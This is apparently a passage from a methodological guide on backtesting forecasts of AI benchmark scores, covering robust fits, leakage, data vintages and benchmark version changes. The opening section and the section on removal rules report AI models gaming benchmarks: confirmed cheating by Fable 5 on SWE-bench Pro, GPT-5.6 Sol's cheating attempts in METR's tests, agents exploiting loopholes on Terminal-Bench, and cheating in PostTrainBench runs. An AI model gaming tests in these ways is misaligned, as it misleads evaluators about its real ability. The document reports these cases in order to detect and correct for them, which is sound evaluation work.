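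Luo and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Pro show how this could happen on a real benchmark. Among the tasks they compared, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 49, but they confirmed cheating on 36 of those. Its successor, Fable 5.1, passed 36, with confirmed cheating on four. Passes without confirmed cheating therefore rose from 13 to 32 while total passes fell. A running maximum of total passes would keep Fable 5's result and show no progress. The two models did not have identical access to the code's history and the network, so the size of the change is uncertain.

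### Robust fits

Robust fitting methods limit the influence of extreme points. Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of squared residuals, which are the vertical distances between the points and the line, so a point twice as far away counts four times as much. The Huber loss treats small residuals in the same way but penalises large ones only in proportion to their size. For a residual r and a threshold k, the loss is

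r² / 2 if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k² / 2 otherwise.

The Theil–Sen method computes the slope between every pair of points and takes the median of those slopes. It then sets the line's height so that the median residual is zero.

Neither method helps much with the four frontier points. They form six pairs, three of which include the false score. Those three pairs have slopes of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.94 logits a month, while the other three have slopes between 0.10 and 0.12. The median slope is 0.165, halfway between the highest slope without the false score and the lowest slope with it, and the forecast is still 82.3%.

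The Huber loss with a threshold of 0.2 logits gives a forecast of 89.3%, which is worse than least squares. Because the false score is the last of the four points, it pulls the line up so far that the correct score from month 7 is further from the line than the false one. The Huber loss then gives less weight to the correct score. A threshold of 0.05 logits lowers the forecast to 75.8%, but a tester in month 12 could not know which threshold to use.

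Both methods work much better on all seven results published by month 12, including those that set no record:

| Fit | Four frontier points | All seven results |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 85.2% | 73.9% |
| Huber loss, threshold 0.2 | 89.3% | 65.9% |
| Theil–Sen | 82.3% | 65.7% |

The running maximum discards the genuine 41% from month 9, along with 22% and 33%, though these scores would have exposed the false one. Fitting all results would keep them, and most models in the invented record are near the frontier. But a real benchmark also has many small, cheap models, so a line through all the results would run well below the best scores. A tester could instead fit only the leading labs' flagship models, if a rule fixed in advance defines which models those are.

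### Leave-one-out checks

A leave-one-out check removes each result in turn, recomputes the frontier and refits the line. It shows whether a forecast depends on a single score. With the false 58% in the record, the month-12 forecasts are:

| Result removed | Forecast for month 18 |
|---|---|
| 20% (month 0) | 88.0% |
| 24% (month 2) | 85.9% |
| 35% (month 7) | 92.4% |
| 58% (month 8) | 65.3% |

Removing the 58% score changes the forecast by 20 points, while removing any other score changes it by at most about 7. This check shows which score to investigate, but not whether that score is wrong.

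Costa used the same check on seven systems that METR had measured with two versions of its time-horizon tests. A slope of 1 between the logarithms of the old and new horizons would mean the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor. The fitted slope was 1.21, and it stayed between 1.13 and 1.28 whichever system Costa left out, so no single system was responsible for the departure from 1. With only seven systems, though, the 95% confidence interval was wider, from 1.02 to 1.39.

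Results from one source may share a fault, and removing them one at a time would then leave the fault in the data. METR removed whole families of similar tasks when it tested its success curves. A benchmark tester can likewise remove all results from one lab or scaffold at once.

### When the jump is real

Robust methods treat a real jump the same way as a false score. Suppose the 58% score in month 8 was genuine and the frontier reached 80% by month 18. The least-squares line through the frontier points would miss by 5 percentage points, while Theil–Sen on all seven results would miss by 14.

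Anyone forecasting in late 2024 would have faced this problem with the first reasoning models. If a series has ten frontier points before a jump, pairs of old points still supply more than half of the Theil–Sen slopes until a fourth new point arrives. With a new record every three months, the estimate would take about a year to move away from the old pace. A fit with the Huber loss also lags, because the loss limits the influence of the first few points after the jump. A leave-one-out check would flag the first reasoning model much as it would flag a model that had cheated.

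Another approach is to keep every score but assume that errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but plausible. Under a normal distribution, the probability of an error beyond four standard deviations is about 1 in 16,000. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common choice, the probability of an error beyond four times its scale is about 1 in 36. The fitted line therefore moves less towards a surprising score, as with the Huber loss. The forecast ranges also have longer tails, so they allow for another jump even if the central forecast lags behind. The drawback is that the ranges are wider in years when nothing unusual happens.

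A few odd results can greatly change a fitted curve with thin tails, as METR's success curves show. The standard logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, yet models occasionally fail such tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task under 15 minutes, the fitted time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Curves with thicker tails might fix this, but in METR's test on unseen families of tasks, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. A tester should therefore compare thicker tails with alternatives, as with any other assumption.

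### Removal rules

The fits can't distinguish cheating from progress, so the decision to remove a score has to be based on evidence about how it was produced. The tester should write down the rule for removing scores before computing any forecast errors. Otherwise they could easily investigate only the scores that hurt a favoured method. The rule also should not depend on a score's distance from the trend. METR reasonably cited the long-term trend, along with other benchmark results, when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. In a backtest, the same reasoning would be circular, because deleting scores that depart from a trend makes trend forecasts look accurate.

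Terminal-Bench has written rules of this kind. The team takes down a submission if its developer altered the test or gave the agent task-specific help. If the agent itself exploited a loophole, for instance by finding a solution online, that attempt scores zero and the rest of the submission stands. The team requires a log of every successful attempt and has an AI judge check them all, because a tester who audits only surprisingly high scores will miss cheating that produced ordinary ones. In less serious cases, the team can suspend a score. When a developer changed the time limits in 2025, apparently in good faith, Terminal-Bench (2025) replaced the developer's score with a footnote until the developer resubmitted.

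The rule also has to say how to count an attempt that involved cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR compared three options:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the 95% interval for the resulting estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is the cautious choice, although it understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly.

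Where external rulings exist, they are the best evidence for a removal rule. The auditors of PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can train other models, published verdicts on 90 of 91 runs and found cheating in 11. An automated check in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) flagged 10 of those 11 without seeing the verdicts. It missed one run whose training script was absent from the log. Luo and colleagues tested their AI judges against two people who each labelled 39 attempts. The judges matched the people on all 31 attempts where the two agreed, but this excludes the eight hardest cases, where they disagreed. Checking attempts one at a time can also miss violations that become visible only when an auditor compares several logs, so DebugML searches across large collections of them.

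Even a good rule will leave some doubtful scores, so the tester should report results with and without them. The next table shows both sets of results for the invented record, backtested from origins at months 6, 12 and 18.

| Treatment of the false 58% | Line's average miss | No-change average miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removed everywhere | 5.8 | 16.7 |
| Kept everywhere | 13.7 | 16.7 |
| Kept in the data for forecasting, removed from the outcomes | 14.3 | 11.0 |

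If nobody exposed the false score until after the forecasts, the last row applies, and it reverses the ranking of the two methods. A tester who published only the first row would report an accuracy for the line that no forecaster could have achieved at the time.

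## Does the test use only what was known on the forecast date?

In the last example, the tester knew that the 58% score was false, but the forecaster did not. Correct scores can also give the tester information that the forecaster lacked, because a score may become public months after the model does.

### The dates attached to a score

A single score can have five dates: when the developer released the model, when somebody ran the test, when the result became public, when a database added it, and when anyone corrected it. On FrontierMath, these dates are far apart. OpenAI published a score for o3 in December 2024 and Epoch AI published a lower one four months later, so a forecaster in January 2025 had only OpenAI's score. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The repaired benchmark followed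 on 12 June, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

A forecaster could have known a score only if it had been published by the forecast date. If the method under test reads only one database, the score must also have been in that database by then. Model release dates are usually the easiest to find, but selecting scores by release date lets in results that were not yet public. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a measurement may come some time after a model's release, or never.

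Suppose a lab in the invented record released its model in month 9 but didn't publish its 41% score until month 13. A forecaster in month 12 would then have known three frontier points instead of four.

| How the tester sorts the results | Line's forecast for month 18 | Line's miss | No-change forecast | No-change miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By release date | 65.3% | 3.3 | 41% | 21 |
| By publication date | 64.2% | 2.2 | 35% | 27 |

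The line hardly moves, but the no-change forecast gets six points worse, so the line's skill score rises from 0.84 to 0.92. The second row is the correct test of what a forecaster could have done in month 12. It still overstates how well the line predicts progress, because part of the line's lead comes from predicting a score that a model had already achieved.

A delay that affects every result does more damage, because it changes the outcomes too. Suppose each result became public three months after release. The public frontier would then be 41% in month 12, 55% in month 18 and 62% in month 24. The tester can fit the line to release dates or to publication dates, and the choice matters a great deal:

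| Forecast | Miss from month 6 | Miss from month 12 | Miss from month 18 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to release dates | 9.4 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 11.4 |
| Line fitted to publication dates | 0.7 | 2.3 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| No change | 17 | 14 | 7 | 12.7 |

A line fitted to release dates predicts the scores of models released by the target date, but these outcomes include only scores published by then. Each forecast is therefore three months ahead of its outcome, and the line loses most of its advantage over a forecast of no change. Either release dates or publication dates will work if the fit and the outcome use the same kind. A tester who uses release dates has to wait for late results before scoring any forecast, and must still hide from the forecaster any scores that were unpublished on the forecast date.

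Sometimes the tester can only narrow a score's publication date to a range. If a score was published between March and May, the end of May is the safe date to use, since it may withhold the score from the forecaster for a while but can't reveal it before publication.

### Vintages in economics

Economists have long had this problem, because governments keep revising figures for output and employment after first publishing them. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, call the data available at a particular date a vintage. They assembled quarterly vintages of the main US figures going back to November 1965. Collecting the data had taken eight years when they published the paper, partly because old publications often gave revised figures without the dates they became available.

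The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs a similar archive called ALFRED. For September 2017, a month with two hurricanes, the first release showed US employment falling by 33,000, but later releases showed it rising by up to 38,000, according to The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* Some revisions take much longer. Officials first put the unemployment rate for January 1990 at 5.3% and changed it to 5.4% six years later, according to FRED's *Terms of Use*.

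Croushore and Stark ran the same rolling backtest of US output growth twice to measure how much the data vintage matters. In one run, the model used only the vintage available on each forecast date, and in the other it used the August 1999 figures throughout. The root mean squared error was 2.38 percentage points with the original vintages and 2.40 with the revised data, so the later information gave no advantage overall. But within separate five-year spans, the two errors differed by about 0.2 points.

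Stark and Croushore (2002), however, found in *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* that error measures can be "deceptively lower" with the latest data, and that results from only five years of quarterly forecasts can depend on the data vintage. Benchmark records are usually shorter than that, so the near-tie over three decades is a poor guide to them. Composite indices are especially suspect. Croushore and Stark cite work by Diebold and Rudebusch showing that the US index of leading indicators predicted industrial production much worse in real time than its revised values suggested.

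### Which AI leaderboards have archives?

The best archive comes from Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena. Arena has released every leaderboard it has published, going back to 2023, with the publication date of each entry. A tester can use the archive to recover the ranking the public saw on a given day.

For some other leaderboards, the saved history of a website's files can serve the same purpose. LMArena's *chatbot-arena-leaderboard*, an older home of the same ranking, has several dated updates from December 2024. When a user asked for past versions of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the reply in *Archived versions of Open LLM Leaderboard* was that there seemed to be no ready-made snapshots, but the file history probably contained the data.

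Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* is a static copy of data from Papers with Code, a site that collected results from research papers. It includes the site's evaluation tables, and Coursera reports that they contain nothing added since July 2025. The archive holds only one version of the tables, so it can't show what they looked like in 2023.

Epoch AI offers its current benchmark data for download and links each external score to its source. The links help a tester find publication dates, but the download contains today's version of the data. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common format for evaluation results, and a larger database of the same name, still being built, already covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Its value for backtesting will depend on how reliably contributors record when each result became public.

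Where no archive exists, the tester has to use dated announcements to reconstruct which scores were known on each forecast date. Anyone who expects to run backtests later can start saving a dated copy of the relevant tables every month.

### When the measure changes

METR's time horizon has changed under the same name. In January, METR (2026) replaced version 1.0 of its tests with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and it moved to different evaluation software. It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, including these:

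| Model | Horizon in version 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon in version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Horizon estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates rest on slightly different sets of models. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 4.6 at the first pace and 6.9 at the second. A backtest that places the forecaster in mid-2025 but uses version 1.1 data therefore shows a steeper trend than anyone could have seen then.

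Mixing the versions is no better, because it can produce a growth figure that matches neither. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold in version 1.0 and 61-fold in version 1.1. Using the old figure for GPT-4 and the new one for GPT-5 gives 40-fold. METR still publishes both series, so a tester can use version 1.0 for forecast dates before January 2026. But that series ends with models from November 2025, so scoring a forecast against a later model requires a way to convert between the versions.

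Costa estimates such links by fitting a line to systems measured with both versions:

g(new score) = a + b × g(old score)

Here g is a chosen scale, such as the logarithm. A trend keeps its slope only if b is 1, so that all scores shift by the same amount on that scale. For METR's two versions, Costa found that b was about 1.21 across seven systems, so a doubling of the old horizon corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise in the new one. This would shorten a 165-day doubling time to 137 days, close to METR's own estimate of 131 days, though the two estimates share much of their data.

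Seven systems are too few to estimate the link precisely. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10% would take about 31 systems with the same spread and noise. The fit also treats the old horizons as exact, although METR's intervals for them are wide.

The choice of scale can decide the answer. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro:

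| Scale | Slope of the link |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit (a similar S-curve, based on the normal distribution) | 1.043 |
| Raw percentage | 1.312 |
| Logarithm | 1.984 |

On the logit scale, MMLU-Pro looks like a simple shift from its predecessor, but on the raw scale it seems to stretch the differences between models by almost a third. Even the logit result is weak evidence, since its 95% interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, answer options and reasoning demands, so Costa treats the comparison as a stress test, not as proof that the two tests measure the same thing.

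A tester who needs to link scores on two versions of a benchmark should estimate the link from systems that had both scores by the forecast origin, using the same scale as the forecasting method. The forecast range should include the uncertainty in the link's slope. If the new version did not exist at the forecast origin, no link could have been estimated then, so the fair test is to compare the forecast with a later score on the old version.

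Correcting for faulty questions also changes the trend. Epoch AI's rescaling of old FrontierMath scores turns 5% into 8.8% and 50% into 87.7%, so a rise from 5% to 50% becomes 4.3 logits instead of 2.9. The corrected scores may be the best estimate of what models could do, but they depend on a review that ended in June 2026. For earlier forecast dates, the forecaster should get the uncorrected scores. Late May 2026 is an awkward forecast date because forecasters knew by then that about a third of the problems were suspect but had no corrected scores.

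### Outcomes change too

The 2025 AI Digest survey asked people to forecast benchmark scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI and the survey's organisers published an analysis of the results. Four of the five benchmarks it covers illustrate problems with the starting value or the outcome.

For OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the analysis first gave the final score as 66.3%. An edit after publication raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. A July update also altered most of the benchmark's tasks, and a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data, so the starting score of 24.5% and the final score come from rather different tests.

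The organisers settled the RE-Bench question with a result on five of its seven tasks. Each task has its own maximum, and the average maximum over all seven is 1.82. The average for five tasks could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. The final score of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if someone had tested them.

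The survey first showed forecasters a best score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, then changed it to 71.7% several weeks later to reflect o3. By then, some forecasters had already reasoned from the lower figure. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%, so a no-change forecast misses by 25.9 points if it starts from 55% and by 9.2 points if it starts from 71.7%. To compute skill scores, a tester therefore needs the date of each answer and the value shown at the time.

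For FrontierMath, the updated starting value of 24% came from OpenAI's own test of o3, but the outcome of 40.7% came from Epoch AI's runs. The highest score for o3 in Epoch AI's data is about 18.7%. The year's gain was therefore about 17 points measured from OpenAI's figure and about 22 points measured from Epoch AI's.

Economists also have to choose which version of an outcome to score against. Croushore and Stark tried three, using the original vintages as inputs each time:

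| Figure used as the outcome | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Latest available, from August 1999 | 2.38 |
| The figure one year after the forecast period | 2.67 |
| The last figure before the next comprehensive revision | 2.80 |

The choice of outcome changed the error by up to 0.42 points, while switching the inputs to revised data never changed it by more than 0.05. A tester who carefully reconstructs the inputs but takes the outcome from today's website may be correcting only the smaller source of error.

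For benchmarks, a sensible default is to grade forecasts against the score that was public three months after the target date, on the version of the test that the forecaster was asked about. The delay leaves time to include late results and correct simple mistakes. Croushore and Stark note the argument that forecasters shouldn't have to predict changes in methodology. That argument applies equally when a benchmark's owner replaces the tasks. If using the latest score instead changes the ranking of forecasting methods, the tester should report both rankings.

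### Leakage through an index or a setting

A capability index can carry later information into an earlier date even if every score in it is dated correctly. Suppose the best model on the forecast date scored 73% on an old benchmark of difficulty 0 and 12% on a new one. Early results put the new benchmark's difficulty at 4. With slopes of 1, the two scores imply capabilities of 1 and 2, which the index averages to 1.5. A year later, results from stronger models lower the new benchmark's estimated difficulty to 3. Both scores now imply a capability of 1, so the model's index value for the original date falls to 1.0. A backtest that starts from 1.0 uses a year of evidence that the forecaster didn't have.

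Any index that is refitted to all its data can leak later information into a backtest. Epoch AI currently fits 264 models and 59 benchmarks together, including the repaired FrontierMath. If someone has since run a 2025 model on it, that model's current index value depends on a test from June 2026. The rule that a model needs at least four scores can also leak information if it is applied to today's table, because it admits a model that had two scores at the origin and gained the others later. The index therefore has to be refitted at each origin with both its scores and its entry rules limited to the data available then.

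METR's time horizons are safer in this respect because METR fits each model separately, so a new model's results don't change the old horizons. In the variant that predicted best in METR's tests, all models share one slope, so a new model's results could change the old horizons.

Choosing settings by looking at the test results also leaks later information into the backtest. In the six-monthly backtest of the invented record, the straight line in raw score had an average miss of 3.2 points and the logit line 5.8. Someone who picks the raw line for that reason can't claim 3.2 points as its expected error, because nobody knew in month 6 which line would do better. In a fairer test, the tester chooses again at each origin. If the tester starts with the logit line and then switches to whichever line has the smaller average miss on forecasts that have already come due, the misses are 9.4, 0.9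 and 5.6 points. Their average is 5.3, so most of the apparent gain came from hindsight.

The same risk grows with every round of improvement. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, tests each change on a fixed set of 1,907 questions with known answers. It acknowledges in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that a team can overfit any benchmark it iterates against, so it also enters live tournaments scored by other people. A single AI benchmark provides far fewer than 1,907 outcomes, so a team can overfit them in far fewer rounds of tuning.

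### Forecasters that learned the outcomes in training

A straight-line fit uses only the scores the tester gives it, but a language model's training data may include the later scores, and instructing the model to ignore them does not remove what it learned. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* concludes that such a model can be backtested only on events after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. For current models that usually leaves a window of a few months, which is too short to test a one-year forecast. Using an older model lengthens the window, but the older model is a weaker forecaster.

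The stated cutoff isn't fully reliable either. A version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023, and its responses disclaimed knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues gave its cutoff as November in the prompt, it produced the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They can't rule out a lucky guess, since October press reports had discussed a visit. FutureSearch has never seen leakage past a cutoff in its own tests. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. Even then, the developer may have added recent facts to the model's standing instructions.

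Web search can reveal information from after the forecast date, even when results are limited to earlier dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize and limited the results to January to September of that year. One page, supposedly from 14 January, mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Search engines also use later information to rank old pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned pages on US politics, although the date only became associated with politics in 2021. Leaderboards are especially risky sources because their owners update them in place, so an old address leads to current scores.

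FutureSearch saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question before the outcome is known, and its forecasting agents can search only those pages. The server enforces the date limit, so an agent can't retrieve later pages. The collection for a benchmark forecast could be much smaller, but it would have to include the leaderboards and model announcements as they stood on the forecast date.

Pretrained time-series models raise the same concern, because their training data may include the test data. Their developers train them on large collections of series so that they can forecast new ones without refitting. For *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues ask developers to declare any overlap between their training data and the 100 test tasks. The declared overlap was 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and none for Chronos-2. The benchmark replaces a model's results on those tasks with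 the scores of an older model that had no overlap, so that no model gains from leakage and every model still has a score on every task. Leaving out Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks that at least one other model had seen did not change the ranking of the remaining models. The safeguard depends on honest declarations, because detecting overlap automatically is still an unsolved research problem.

A declaration can also miss indirect leakage. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of the German DAX and the American S&P 500, two share indices that rise and fall together. A model trained on one of them through a crisis has learned something about the other, even without training on it. The paper tests this by training two models on series other than the one they must forecast, one with data from the test period and one without. Scores on two science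 benchmarks would be correlated in the same way, since the same new models tend to raise both. The training data therefore need a cutoff date, because removing only the target benchmark would leave this leakage in place.

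## Which forecasting methods have done best in published backtests?

A two-step method has the lowest published error for forecasting the frontier score on a benchmark. It extrapolates a general measure of capability over time, then converts the result into a benchmark score. The test behind this finding used 38 open-weight models and didn't include a no-change forecast for comparison. Few other backtests of AI benchmark scores exist, and most test forecasts of something else, such as the size of the next record, a capability index, or one model's score on newer questions. Errors can be compared only within the same study.

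### Early tests on records and training compute

Erdil and Sevilla believed their 2023 study to be the first on forecasting machine-learning benchmarks. They collected results up to November 2021 from Papers with Code, which gave them 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks. They converted every score to an error rate and measured each improvement by how far it lowered the logit of that rate. Their model is

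log(improvement) = α + β × log(t) + noise

where t is 1 for the first improvement on a benchmark, 2 for the second, and so on. Each benchmark has its own α, but the model assumes that these values come from one common distribution. A benchmark with only a few improvements therefore borrows information from the rest. All benchmarks share the same β, which came out at −0.57. At that value, the typical fourth improvement is about 45% as large as the first.

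The test held back the last improvement on each of the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements, and predicted it from the other 967 improvements.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean L² error (large misses count more) |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 16.9% | 24.0% |
| Improvements shrink exponentially | 10.8% | 17.3% |
| Improvements shrink by the power law above | 10.6% | 16.9% |

The power law's skill score against the no-improvement forecast is 0.37, measured on absolute error. This score overstates how useful the power law would have been to a forecaster. Every held-back result was an improvement, so the no-improvement forecast was wrong in all 254 cases, and the model never had to predict when an improvement would come. The fit could also use improvements on other benchmarks that came after the one it was predicting.

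Erdil and Sevilla forecast timing for video-game speedruns, in which players compete to finish a game as fast as possible. Eight weeks ahead, their method had an error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change. They did not repeat that test on AI benchmarks.

The speedruns also show when borrowing information from other series improves forecasts. Erdil and Sevilla fitted a shared model once, to the first few records in every series, and used it to predict all the later improvements. They also fitted a separate model to each series, which could use every record in that series before the one being predicted. The next table gives the L² errors.

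| Records per series given to the shared model | No improvement | Separate model for each series | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.55% | 3.54% | 3.29% |
| 10 | 3.33% | 3.22% | 3.20% |
| 30 | 1.36% | 1.25% | 1.27% |

When forecasts began after three records, the shared model did clearly better than the separate models, which were hardly better than predicting no improvement, even though they could use later records. When forecasts began after 30 records, the separate models did slightly better. Most AI benchmarks have few records, so they are closer to the three-record case.

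Later studies have replaced this one as a guide to current benchmarks. Its data end a year before ChatGPT's release, and newer methods forecast the score on a given date instead of the size of the next improvement.

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) used training compute to predict benchmark scores. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen found that compute could predict overall performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, but not performance on individual tasks. Pimpale and colleagues later compared compute with other inputs, and a 2026 study tested whether the relationship between compute and scores lasts from one quarter to the next.

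### Six routes to a frontier score

Pimpale and colleagues used the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics), GPQA (hard science questions), MuSR (multistep reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge). Their backtest includes 38 models released between March 2023 and September 2024. All are open-weight models, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so the "frontier" leaves out GPT-4 and Claude.

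They sorted the models by release date into four groups and forecast the second, third and fourth in turn, each time using all the earlier groups (an expanding window).

The one-step methods fit a logistic curve that predicts the benchmark score directly from either the model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute. Developers often train small models on far more data than is compute-efficient, to make them cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that should have produced an equally good model.

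The two-step methods put a measure of general capability in between:

capability = c × input + d

score = σ(e × capability + f)

In these equations, σ is the logistic function, and c, d, e and f are numbers estimated from the data. One measure of capability is the first principal component (PC-1), the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, which reflects users' votes between pairs of answers. The first equation uses only frontier models. The second uses all models, on the assumption that a given capability leads to the same score whether or not a model is at the frontier, so the conversion from capability to benchmark score is based on many more models than a curve through the frontier would be.

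Two inputs and three options for the middle step (PC-1, Elo or none) make six methods. Their root mean squared errors on frontier models, in percentage points, were:

| Middle step | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |

Using PC-1 as an intermediate step cut the error by about a third when the input was the release date, but by only about an eighth when it was compute. With compute as the input, using Elo as the intermediate step did much worse than using compute alone. A forecaster could not have seen this from the fit, since the straight line from compute to Elo had an R² above 0.91 on the frontier models.

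A separate test shows that the Elo rating itself was not the problem. Pimpale and colleagues gave the second step each new model's actual value on a measure and scored the predictions for all models, not just those at the frontier.

| Known value for the new model | Root mean squared error, in points |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 6.8 |
| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

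Elo came a close second here, so most of the 19.7-point error probably came from extending the line from compute to Elo.

The release date was the worst predictor in this test, although it gave the best frontier forecasts. A model's release date doesn't indicate its size. Qwen2.5-72B and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B were released within days of each other in September 2024, but they scored 56% and 17% on MMLU-Pro. Forecasters should therefore use compute or known results to predict a particular new model's score.

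There are several reasons for caution about the six-method table. Its two columns may not cover the same models, because the compute column counts a model as frontier if no model with less compute beat it, whatever their release dates. The data also include some suspicious scores. Qwen2.5-72B has the highest Elo rating of the 38 models but is recorded as scoring 1% on MATH Level 5, where its predecessor scored 38%. A grading problem seems more likely than a real drop. A false low score can't enter the frontier, but it can distort the second step, which uses every model.

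The paper's most serious omission is a no-change forecast, but its appendix lists the scores and release dates needed for a rough comparison. On MMLU-Pro, the best score rose from 41% to 45%, 52%, 54% and 56% over the test period. A no-change forecast at each origin would have missed the new records by 2 to 9 points. On IFEval, it would have missed by 21 points when Llama 3 70B raised the best score from 60% to 81%. Across all six benchmarks, the no-change forecast has a root mean squared error between 6 and 12 points, depending on where the groups divide, whether ties count as records, and how the errors are averaged.

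Even the best method's 8.2 points falls inside that range, so the backtest doesn't establish that any of the six methods beats a no-change forecast over a few months. The scoring also puts that forecast at a disadvantage, because it skips any group without a frontier model. The two-step methods should have a bigger advantage at longer horizons, where the frontier has more time to move, but the backtest didn't include any.

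### Why the second-best method made the real forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their forecasts of 2026, although PC-1's error was 1.3 points lower in the backtest. With so few frontier models, that difference could easily be chance. PC-1 requires results on a common set of benchmarks, which many frontier models lack, whereas almost all of them have a Chatbot Arena Elo rating. Pimpale and colleagues ruled out compute because developers no longer disclose it for most frontier models.

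Elo has another advantage over PC-1 in long-range forecasts. It is based on comparisons between models, so it has no ceiling, whereas PC-1 stops rising once models max out the benchmarks behind it. But an Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, so Pimpale and colleagues suggest interpreting a forecast rating as a measure of how good a model would be if it were rated that far above today's models.

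The backtest used benchmarks of questions and short problems, while the real forecasts were for benchmarks that test agents on repairing software, solving security challenges and doing machine-learning research. The conversion from Elo to a score relied on 17 newly tested models for the software and security tasks, and on only eight for the research tasks. The backtest supports the general approach but gives no error estimate for the agent benchmarks.

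### The best score for a given amount of compute

Compute may still be useful for the narrower question of how high a model can score with a given amount of training compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using thousands of open-weight models and the same six benchmarks as Pimpale and colleagues. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below. They chose the 98th percentile instead of the maximum because a few models have abnormally high scores.

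The backtest divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering one quarter each up to March 2025. Curves were fitted on one period and tested on the next, which gave three tests. The simplest baseline was a constant that ignored compute and predicted that the previous period's 98th percentile would hold for new models of every size. This is close to a no-change forecast for the top of the range.

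| Method | Pinball loss, in points | Average coverage error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, ignoring compute | 0.62 | 3.6 |
| A separate constant for each band of compute | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| Flexible rising curve | 0.49 | 2.4 |
| Logistic curve | 0.49 | 2.2 |

The logistic curve had 21% lower pinball loss than the constant, and the crude compute bands had 20% lower loss. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing the compute at all, and the exact shape of the curve hardly mattered.

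Zhang and colleagues found that the curves performed well on four of the benchmarks, where coverage stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. However, only 2% of new models should exceed the curve, so a two-point error could mean that twice as many did. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many new models exceeded the curve in the earliest test. Mathematics scores at a given level of compute were still rising at the time.

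The results apply to open models one quarter ahead, within the range of compute that both periods covered. They don't show what happens when a developer trains a larger model than anyone has before, which is what frontier forecasters usually want to know.

### Trends in a capability index

When Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their capability index from September 2024, the forecast was slightly too low for the following year. They show this in a chart but give no error figure and don't compare the forecast with a no-change forecast or any other method, so the test shows only the direction of the error.

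The line may also depend on hindsight. Ho and colleagues don't say whether they re-estimated the index using only the scores available in September 2024. If they used values from the full fit, later scores influenced the line, and a line drawn at the time could have had a larger or smaller error.

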